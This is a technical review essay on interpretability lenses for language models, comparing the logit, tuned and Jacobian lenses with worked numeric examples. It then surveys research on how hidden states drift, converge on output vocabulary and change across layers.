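A state can contain the answer even when the logit lens decodes the wrong token. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with the output vector (1, 0) and B with the output vector (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. A middle layer stores A along the positive half of the second axis and B along the negative half of the first, so the lens decodes A as B. A later layer then rotates every state clockwise by 90 degrees, which aligns each token's state with its output vector.

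| Token the state represents | State before rotation | Lens result | State after rotation | Lens result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | B, with probability 0.88 | (2, 0) | A, with probability 0.88 |
| B | (−2, 0) | B, with probability 0.88 | (0, 2) | B, with probability 0.88 |

Before the rotation, the lens gives the same probabilities for both states, even though they are perpendicular and a simple classifier could separate them every time. The rotation moves the information about which token comes next to where the unembedding can use it, without adding any new information.

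The later layer does this just by adding (2, −2) to the first state and (2, 2) to the second.

A low probability under the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model has yet to make a prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. The lens gave that word almost no probability in layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model, and the paper concludes that the model had not yet "decided" on any token. But the lens would give the same result if the model had already predicted the word and stored it in a different form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the lens's assumption that intermediate states are already in the output format a critical limitation.

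How much real models rotate their states is an empirical question, but nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect little rotation. One is the argument from addition that Jiang and colleagues also make. The other is that training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Small changes can still build up across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Two very large dimensions, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After they removed these dimensions, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. They call this representational drift. It could come from rotation, or from some directions growing while others shrink.

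### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution is to translate each state into the last layer's format before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Here A is a square matrix, which can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates, and b is a constant vector. Together they form an affine map, which the team calls a translator. Each layer has its own translator.

The constant stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added, which the logit lens treats as zero. The constant alone isn't enough in the two-token example, because adding the same vector to both states still gives identical results for A and B. Setting the matrix A to a 90-degree clockwise rotation corrects both results.

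The model's own weights stay frozen during training. Each translator starts by leaving the state unchanged, and training then adjusts A and b to minimise

KL(model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

averaged over many texts. The target is the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

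The team evaluated the tuned lens by its perplexity, which is lower when the lens assigns higher probability to the actual next token. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less from model to model. It also greatly reduced the bias in GPT-Neo.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens ranked the actual next token first at each layer of a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens.

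| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Applying a single affine map to the state halfway through the model nearly doubles the accuracy, but still leaves it at less than half the final figure. Most of the late improvement therefore comes from something the later layers do that this map can't reproduce, not just from a change of format.

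A translator can often work at layers it wasn't trained on. When Belrose and colleagues applied Pythia 12B translators to other layers, predictions got only slightly worse at nearby layers. The drop in quality was larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between the drop and the matrices' similarity was −0.78). This supports the idea of gradual drift, since sudden changes of format at every layer would make a translator useless even one layer away.

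Fine-tuning doesn't seem to change the format much either. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself.

### Could the translator be doing the model's work?

Each layer's translator for Pythia 12B has about 26 million adjustable weights, so it might compute predictions the model hasn't reached yet. Suppose the state at "is" contains "France" and "capital" in the middle layers, but the model doesn't compute "Paris" until later. A translator could learn to send the direction for each country towards the output vector for its capital. The lens would then show "Paris" several layers too early.

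Belrose and colleagues partly address this by training the translator to match the model's output instead of the true next token, so training doesn't push it to learn facts the model hasn't learned. But the translator could still learn the shortcut to "Paris", because the model will eventually predict "Paris" and training rewards the translator for predicting it early.

Their other answer is a causal test called causal basis extraction, which checks whether the lens and the model depend on the same parts of the state:

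1. Find the direction in the state that matters most to the tuned lens. To erase a direction, set the state's component along it to the average over many texts, and measure the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after.
2. Find the next most important direction among those perpendicular to the first, and repeat.
3. Erase each direction from the model's own states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

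At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

The team also tested whether changing a state affects the lens's and the model's predictions in the same way. They replaced the state's values along its ten most important directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the two sets of probabilities. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed more closely in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

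These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, but they don't show that the model has already turned that information into a prediction. In the example, erasing "France" would stop both the lens and the model from producing "Paris", so the shortcut would pass the first test.

There is some evidence that such shortcuts happen. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step and found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. For studying intermediate steps, the paper favors the logit lens or its own Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a state on later output.

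But the tuned lens's middle readouts are sometimes better than the model's output, so they aren't just early copies of the final answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens's predictions at intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final predictions were. Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when they gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models worked examples with wrong answers. Accuracy on the next question peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

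Results from the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible* support the same conclusion. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at one or more layers for 47% of tokens, while the final output was correct for only 39%. Some of this 8-point difference may be luck, since there are thirteen chances to get each token right. The lens's affine map can't create information that the state lacks, but it can combine information that the model leaves separate. The results therefore don't show that the model itself had formed the better prediction.

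### Why early readouts favour common words

The same difficulty affects the best-known recent tuned-lens result. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

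Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with a statistical guess and refine it as they take in more context. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20.

The logit lens gives the opposite result for the early layers, where its top tokens are mostly outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers, and ran two checks to see whether the tuned lens was also biased.

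They first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token with the average in the model's final output, and found a close match. But a lens whose output didn't depend on the text at all could also pass this check. If it gave every passage the same distribution, with "the" at 5% and every other token lower, its averages could match the model's perfectly, yet it would always rank "the" first.

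For the second check, they cut the weight of "the" in the training objective by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the translators. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This is stronger evidence, but the other common tokens kept their full weight, so the translators could still have learned a general preference for common words that extended to "the".

It therefore remains unclear where the early guess comes from. The translator's constant approximates what later layers add on average. If those layers add a preference for common words, the constant will make it appear in the readout of layer 1, before the model has added it. One test would be to apply the translator to the average state at layer 1. If this produced the same common words, their appearance would not be evidence of how the model had processed a particular passage.

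Gupta and colleagues supported another of their findings with a test that doesn't depend on the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the readouts suggest that the model first moves all the valid options to the top and then chooses between them. For the test, they took the state from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with the options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after an early swap, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one. The tuned lens had placed the change at about the right layer in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

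### What translation recovers and what it leaves

Recent work supports the idea that drift is a large part of why middle layers are unreadable. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model made of units designed to be easy to interpret. Decoding accuracy in its middle layers was 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens.

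Oskin also decoded what individual MLP units add to the stream. With the logit lens, 38.7% of them pointed towards a recognisable category of words. Allowing either lens raised this to 65.3%. Some of the remaining 35% or so respond to things like the boundary between two clauses, for which there may be no suitable word. These proportions may not hold in other models, because this one has an unusual design.

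For one of Oskin's prompts, "It was the best of times, it was the", the logit lens shows words related to the answer, "worst", only in the last three layers, while the tuned lens shows "worst" and "opposite" about six layers earlier. Part of this difference may come from the choice of token position, because the logit-lens readouts all come from the last token, while the tuned-lens readouts come from whichever token looked most relevant.

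Learned lenses don't always make intermediate states easier to interpret. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to the positions where a model receives parts of an image. The share of interpretable readouts rose by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder, and fell for the other three.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its state. The vectors don't decode to the right answers under the logit lens, and a simplified tuned lens hardly helped. The largest improvement was from 3.4% to 5.3% of decoded tokens. The paper takes this as evidence against the idea that the vectors encode the answers in a rotated form. But its lens could only rescale each coordinate separately, not rotate the state, so it was poorly suited to testing that idea.

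The logit lens can also miss information that trained classifiers detect easily. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that combine text, images and sound, the correct answer had almost no signal under the logit lens at any layer of three models. Linear classifiers detected a misleading signal in the same models with 83% to 99% accuracy. Because the classifiers tested for the misleading signal and not the correct answer, their accuracy doesn't prove that the correct answer was also present. In five other models, the answer was readable in the middle layers but faded before the output.

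*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) compares a linear probe with the logit lens more directly, using counting. The probe predicted the number of items in a prompt almost perfectly from the average state over those items (R² = 0.997). The logit lens gave the right number from the same averages at most 23.4% of the time. The model's final answers were right only 38.6% of the time, so the model often failed to use the count too.

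The directions that the probe used for the count were almost perpendicular to the output vectors, with an average absolute cosine of 0.0074. Fine-tuning on counting problems raised the accuracy to 51.5% and the cosine to 0.028, which is still an angle of about 88 degrees.

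## Do late layers converge on the output vocabulary?

The last layer must converge on the output vocabulary, because the logit lens there gives the model's own output. A plot of agreement between the lens and the output therefore ends at 100% for every model, even an untrained one.

The residual stream also makes some of the approach to the final state inevitable. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the others, and ignore the input vector. The cosine between the state after layer ℓ and the final state is then √(ℓ/32), which is 0.71 after layer 16, 0.94 after layer 28 and 0.98 after layer 31. The states get steadily closer to the final one even though no layer specifically prepares for output. To indicate a separate output stage, the approach would have to start at a particular depth or be much faster than this.

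Even the last state doesn't have to lie close to the output vector of the token it predicts. Suppose the normalised state has length 64 (typical for a model with 4,096 dimensions), each output vector has length 1, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the state's cosine with the vector for "Paris" is 0.25, the logit for "Paris" is 16. If every other logit is near 0, "Paris" gets a probability of about 99%, even though the angle between the state and the "Paris" vector is 76 degrees.

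So the open questions are where hidden states start to favour the final prediction, how suddenly this happens, and whether the states also align more closely with token vectors.

### The Jacobian lens

Much of the recent evidence on depth comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If we push an intermediate state slightly in some direction, the final state changes slightly as well. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this change for every possible direction of the push. With h(ℓ, t) for the state at position t after layer ℓ, the lens uses an average:

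J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then continues like the logit lens:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

In the earlier two-token example, the late layer's Jacobian is the 90-degree rotation. The logit lens decoded the state (0, 2) as B. Multiplying that state by the Jacobian gives (2, 0), which correctly decodes as A.

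*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains why the Jacobian is less likely than a tuned lens to skip ahead to the answer. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny push, which hardly changes what the later layers' nonlinear steps do, so it doesn't set off the further associations that a full-strength concept would.

The average includes later positions, so the lens ranks words the model may output soon as well as the next word. According to the review, versions restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

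The Jacobian lens also gives each token a direction at every layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this direction as v = J(ℓ)ᵀu, where u is the token's output vector scaled by the weights of the final normalisation. A state scores highly for "spider" if it points along v, which can be far from u. Reading "spider" in a middle layer with this lens is therefore not evidence that the state aligns with the output vocabulary, because that alignment is measured against u. The two directions coincide only when J(ℓ) is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

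This also happens at the last layer by construction. No layers remain, so a change to the final state at one position stays the same size and affects no other position. In a text of S tokens, S of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs of positions contribute an identity matrix and the rest contribute zero. The average is therefore the identity multiplied by 2/(S + 1), and the final normalisation removes that factor. *JLence*, a personal project that rebuilt the lens for four open models, used this exact value to check its code.

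### Three blocks of layers

Gurnee and colleagues report most of their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100. The main changes, which they place at "L38" and "L92", are therefore at relative depths of about 0.38 and 0.92, not at layers 38 and 92.

The sampled layers are roughly four percentage points apart, so only two come after 0.92. The paper acknowledges that this sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

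To find the blocks, the team listed every token's lens direction at each layer and compared the layers with CKA. The layers fell into an early block covering about a third of the model, a long middle block and a small late one. Three other measurements change at about the same depths:

| Measurement | Before about 0.38 | From 0.38 to 0.92 | After about 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
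| How often one top token persists across nearby positions | About the chance level | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the lens directions span | Small | Most of them | Rises again |

The persistence measurement shows that the middle states hold something other than an early prediction of the next token. The next token usually changes from one position to the next, so if the middle readouts were early predictions, their top token would change at almost every position too. The topic of a sentence, by contrast, usually stays the same across positions.

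In one example, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token switched to "edly", the next piece of the word. The lens could thus read the states as vocabulary long before it ranked the model's next output token first.

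The block pattern is weaker evidence than these readouts because it compares only the lens directions. J(ℓ) must approach the identity near the output, and every token's direction must approach its output vector, so some late block would appear whatever the hidden states contained. The jump in accuracy and the fall in persistence both come from real hidden states.

#### Does the lens create the early boundary?

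Gurnee and colleagues point out that their early boundary could come from the lens. Either the first third of the model contains nothing that could be put into words, or the average Jacobian fails to find what is there.

Averaging could easily hide such content. Suppose pushing an early state in some direction raises the probability of "river" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the direction has an effect in every context. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, released with lenses for several open models, reports that a variant with a different rule for computing derivatives gives cleaner readouts in early layers, so at least part of the early noise may come from the method.

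To check the boundary without the lens, the team gave the model an ambiguous word. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured where the resulting state h fell on the line between the states for the two pure inputs, A and B:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

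The share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A. Across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, it changed smoothly with the mixture in the early layers. From a relative depth of about 0.38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as the mixture changed.

So something in the model does change at that depth, regardless of the lens results. The test doesn't show that the change involves vocabulary, because a network could represent its choice between two countries in any format. It also doesn't support the late boundary, since the switch stays about equally sharp from 0.38 to the end.

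#### Open models

The broad pattern appears in open models, but the boundaries between layer blocks are less clear. The reviewer worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They found similar blocks but counted four or five bands, with two or three overlapping ones in the middle.

*JLence* measured how often the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token first. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B, at relative depths of 0.45 to 0.62, the Jacobian lens did so for 11% to 14% of tokens and the logit lens for 6% to 8%. Both rates rose sharply in the last zone, where the logit lens overtook the Jacobian lens. This is good evidence that late states are in the output format, because applying the unembedding matrix directly predicts the model's next token better than applying an average correction first.

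The project also tracked one answer, "Paris", through four models, using a prompt for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table shows when "Paris" came near the top of each lens's ranking.

| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | Layers 7–13 | About layer 22 (depth 0.79) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layers 8–10 | About layer 22 (0.79) |
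| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Layers 7–8 | About layer 18 (0.69) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 (0.74) |

"Near the top" here means anywhere from first in Gemma-2-9B to about 89th in Gemma-2-2B under the Jacobian lens. Even 89th is far higher than the logit lens ranked "Paris" in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B. Those ranks fell between about 50,000th and 120,000th in a vocabulary of roughly 152,000, as we would expect for a random token. The state carried information that would lead to "Paris", but it didn't favour the output vector for "Paris" over those of other tokens.

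This result comes from one prompt in an unreviewed project, but another worked example is consistent with it. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tested the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 under the Jacobian lens, while the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29.

GPT-2 is an exception. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the small model, the logit lens gave the token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every depth. Because the small model's states fit the output format this well from the start, its late layers have little room to converge further.

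Some of that early success comes from common words, though. When the author subtracted a constant term that favours frequent tokens, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. The author is also a self-described beginner, and the other lens was sensitive to its set-up. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved its typical early rank from about 8,300 to about 400, probably because this excluded the massive first token. It still didn't beat the logit lens.

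Neuronpedia (2026), a website for inspecting models' internals, offers Jacobian lenses for 12 open models, so researchers could easily measure the same profile in more model families.

### Separable early, aligned late

Lenses only rank tokens, so measuring vocabulary alignment requires the cosine itself.

Yang, Cho and colleagues studied classification prompts in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (2025). These prompts give a model a few labelled examples and then a new one to label. The study distinguished separability, which is how well a simple classifier can sort the model's hidden states by class, from alignment, which is how closely those states point along the output vector for the right label. Separability emerged in early layers, and alignment developed later.

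In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B with three datasets. The model had to label film reviews as positive or negative, sort news articles into four topics, or sort questions into six types. At each layer, they measured separability by training a logistic regression on the states, and alignment by taking the cosine between the states and the correct label's output vector.

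On all three datasets, separability peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment improved only in the final layers. For a film review, the middle states already contain enough information to tell praise from criticism, but they don't yet point towards the word "positive" or "negative". This late improvement in alignment is the clearest direct evidence that late layers move states towards particular token vectors.

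Early separability doesn't mean the model has made its decision early, because a classifier can use information that the model never uses, as in the counting example.

The two stages also involve different parts of the network. Yang and colleagues switched off different types of attention heads and found that separability depended mainly on heads that attend to the previous token. Alignment depended more on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. In a prompt with labelled examples, these heads can copy the label words, so late alignment may involve copying a word from the context as well as changing the format of information already at the last position.

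The raw cosine needs a control to show how much of the rise is specific to the answer. Choraria and colleagues note that a few directions dominate the unembedding matrix, so even unrelated tokens have similar vectors. Suppose the cosine with "positive" rises from 0.02 to 0.20 over the last few layers, while the cosine with "negative" rises from 0.02 to 0.19. Nearly all of the increase would then be a move towards token vectors in general. Subtracting the average output vector, or also plotting the cosine with the wrong labels, would separate this general move from a move towards the answer.

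Convergence also depends on the prompt. Choraria and colleagues decoded the film-review states at every layer and counted how many tokens effectively shared the probability. When the prompt included labelled examples, this number fell sharply in the later layers, leaving little besides the labels. Without examples, the probability stayed spread over many tokens. Late layers therefore don't narrow every state to one or two words, and prompts that call for a label will make convergence look sharper than it is in ordinary text.

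### Llama-2's detour through English

An older experiment found states that could be read as words before they came close to token vectors. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave short translation prompts to Llama-2 models, which are trained mostly on English. After four examples, a prompt might give the French word "fleur" and ask for the Chinese, "花". They applied the logit lens at the last position and compared the probability of the Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower", even though neither language in the task was English.

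The lens's predictions went through three phases. At first, the lens spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, and neither the English nor the Chinese word stood out. From about the middle of the network, the right concept appeared, but in English. Near the end, the Chinese word overtook the English one. In the largest model, this last phase took up roughly the final ten of its 80 layers.

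The team also measured "token energy", which is how strongly a state points along the output vectors taken together, compared with how strongly those vectors point along one another. Energy stayed low throughout the middle, English phase and rose only in the last phase. The lens therefore produced confident predictions in the English phase even though most of the state lay outside the directions that matter for output. As in Choraria and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, states became readable before they moved close to token vectors.

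#### Does the model translate into English first?

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers use a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than the obvious reading, that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then into "花".

A lens can show English even when the state has no language component. Suppose a middle state is 20M, where M is a vector of length 1 for the concept of a flower. Let the output vector for "flower" be 1.1M + 0.5E and the one for "花" be M + 0.5C, where E and C stand for English and Chinese, and M, E and C are perpendicular to one another. The logits are 22 and 20, so "flower" gets 88% of the probability that the two words share, only because its output vector has a slightly larger concept part.

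If a late layer adds 8C to the state, the logit for "花" rises to 24 while that for "flower" stays at 22, so the Chinese word now has the 88% probability. The cosine between the states before and after this change is 0.93, so a small addition can completely switch the readout's language.

The review of the workspace paper raises a similar worry about the English words that appear in Claude's middle layers. It suggests that English output vectors may be longer, which would place English tokens among the top results more often. The reviewer still thinks the evidence on the whole favours English as the model's default.

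Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by inserting the state from one translation prompt into another at the same layer and checking which word the model produced. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other. They also replaced a concept's state with an average taken over prompts in several languages, and translation improved. Averaging should have made translation worse if the middle layers held the word in one particular language.

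The same experiments showed that the state encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. The model therefore already encodes Chinese as the output language before the readout switches to Chinese, and it uses that information near the end. This fits Tezuka and Inoue's finding that language-specific neurons are mostly in the final layer.

Languages other than English can also appear before the output. When *JLence* ran the Eiffel Tower prompt, which is entirely in English, the Chinese word for Paris appeared in late layers. The Qwen models in that project have a large Chinese vocabulary, so which language appears probably depends on the balance of languages in training rather than on anything special about English.

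The words in the middle layers may control the output language in some models but not in others. In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude now answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez", but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The language of the continuation must have come from information outside those two directions.

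When *JLence* tried the same exchange on smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the continuation also turned into fluent French. *JLence* suggests that small models may use one direction for both purposes, but its method was also simpler than the original in several ways.

### Refining a prediction or computing one

Late layers could be converting a finished prediction into the output format, or they could still be computing the prediction. Removing layers and seeing how the output changes helps distinguish these possibilities.

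In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, without retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changes near the first and last layers did the most damage, and deleting the first layer was the worst.

From these and other measurements, they proposed four stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next layers build up features of the text. From about halfway, the states align more with the vocabulary as "prediction neurons", which raise the logits of small groups of related tokens, become common. Near the end, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular groups of tokens, become more common. The last stage removes features that the prediction no longer needs.

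This final stage would explain why the persistent topic words disappear from the Jacobian lens as the next token becomes dominant. Converging on one token partly means removing the others. In the citrus example, the model has to write "edly", and a strong push towards "orange" would interfere with that.

Deleting a layer can leave the output unchanged even if the prediction wasn't finished before that layer. Suppose the right token trails its closest rival by 4 logits at mid-depth, and each of the next ten layers adds 1 to its score, so it finishes 6 ahead. Deleting any one of the ten leaves it 5 ahead, so the output doesn't change. But the right token is still behind after the first three of those layers, and deleting all ten would leave it 4 behind. Lad and colleagues similarly describe the third stage as an ensemble of many small votes.

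In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half of a model added much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than layers in the first half, with a clear change around the middle. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later computation. They concluded that these layers mostly refine the probabilities for the current token.

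They then looked for signs that models use more depth on harder problems. On questions that require several reasoning steps, they found no evidence that the models used deeper layers to combine the intermediate results. When they fitted linear maps from a shallow model's states to a deeper model's, layers at the same relative depth matched best. A deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers instead of adding new kinds of work at the end.

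The finding about multi-step questions may not hold for every model. *J-Space* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successive depths. This looks like a chain of intermediate results, most of which happened before the late layers. The review reports that the arithmetic results could not be reproduced on Qwen 3.6 27B, and attributes this to either a weaker model or a mistake in the replication.

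The size of a late addition is also an imperfect measure of its effect on the prediction. In the flower example, an addition that left the cosine at 0.93 reversed the model's choice of word. Length alone can't distinguish a layer that refines a settled prediction from one that determines which of two close candidates ranks first. To tell them apart, we need to know how often the top token changes and on which inputs.

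Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to read predictions from intermediate layers. On sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B's readouts favoured "positive" by default, on average, up to the last layer. For reviews with the answer "negative", the decisive change must often have come very late. For facts whose answers take several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token emerged much deeper in the network than the later ones. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is easy to predict, so the late layers change the prediction little.

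Average accuracy over ordinary text hides this difference because so many tokens are as easy to predict as "York". A model could keep most of its accuracy after losing a late layer and still fail on the tokens where that layer had determined the prediction.

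## Is the late rise in similarity a return to the vocabulary?

Near the output, hidden states increasingly favour the token the model will produce, and in some models they turn towards that token's output vector. In roughly the same layers, the states for different questions become more alike. They may become alike because they are returning to the vocabulary space, but these two observations alone don't establish that.

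Convergence on the output vocabulary can't explain the late rise in similarity by itself. Suppose a model is about to output "Paris" for one prompt and "seven" for another, and the output vectors for the two words are perpendicular. As each final state aligns with its own word's vector, the cosine similarity between the two states approaches 0.

Even states that make the same prediction need not be similar. In the earlier example, a state with a cosine of only 0.25 with the output vector for "Paris" gave "Paris" a probability of about 99%. Two such states have the same component along that vector, which contributes 0.25², or about 0.06, to the cosine between them. Their remaining components could point the same way or opposite ways, so the "Paris" prediction alone allows a total anywhere from −0.88 to 1. If the states for different inputs become much more similar near the output, they must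 therefore share something beyond what their predictions require.

### What late states could have in common

Shao and colleagues attribute the late rise to a shared output language. English questions usually get English answers, so the late layers could add a component to every English state that raises the scores of English tokens.

The answer format could also explain the late rise in similarity. The ProofWriter questions all offer the same three answers, and a chat model may open many answers with the same word, so the states could be similar because they lead to the same few tokens, whatever the language.

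Common words could have a similar effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in Pythia 410M that act largely through one "token frequency direction". Moving a state along this direction brings the prediction closer to or further from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. If the late layers push most states the same way along it, those states become more alike. The shared component could also have no effect on the predictions.

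A component shared by every input should raise the similarity between an English question and a Chinese one about as much as between two English questions. But Shao and colleagues report that in Llama, the similarity between ProofWriter questions and their Chinese translations falls to 0.357 at the last layer. A universal component can therefore contribute at most about 0.36 to the cosine similarity there, unless other parts of the states point in opposite directions and offset some of its contribution.

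If the similarity between two English questions ends up well above 0.36, most of the excess must come from something that English prompts share with each other but not with Chinese ones. That could be the output language, the particular answer words or the common words of English. Pairs of English questions that call for answers in different languages would help to separate these, because the rise should largely disappear for such pairs if the output language causes it.

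### A direction that leaves predictions untouched

A shared component can have no effect on predictions because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every term by eᶜ, which then cancels:

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A direction in the residual stream has this effect if its dot product with every output vector is the same. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with output vector (1, 1) and B with output vector (−1, 1). Ignoring the final normalisation for now, adding (0, 10) to a state adds 10 to both logits.

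| State | Logit for A | Logit for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| (2, 10) | 12 | 8 | 0.98 |
| (−2, 10) | 8 | 12 | 0.02 |

The original states, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), have a cosine of −1. After the addition, the cosine is 96/104, or about 0.92, but the two states still produce opposite predictions with the same confidence. A similarity profile would show a steep late rise even though the logit lens would show no change.

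A real vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has dimensions, so a perfectly neutral direction is unlikely. But a direction can be nearly neutral if all the output vectors have nearly the same component along it.

#### What the final normalisation changes

The final normalisation limits how much a model can add in this way, because it scales every state to a fixed length. If that length is √2, the state (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and gives A a probability of 0.94, while the state (2, 10) becomes (0.28, 1.39) and gives A a probability of 0.64. The large shared part takes up most of the fixed length, which leaves less for the part that separates A from B.

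A is still the more likely token, because the normalisation shrinks all the logit differences by the same factor. The learned weights applied after the rescaling can offset this shrinkage. Multiplying the first coordinate by 5.1 would restore the probability to 0.94. A trained model can therefore have a large shared component and still make confident predictions, but any change in the size of that component changes the model's confidence.

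Some models seem to use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 7B that write mainly to directions the unembedding matrix maps close to zero. These neurons act through the normalisation to change the model's confidence without changing which token it predicts. If they push the states for many inputs in the same direction, those states become more alike for reasons unrelated to any particular word.

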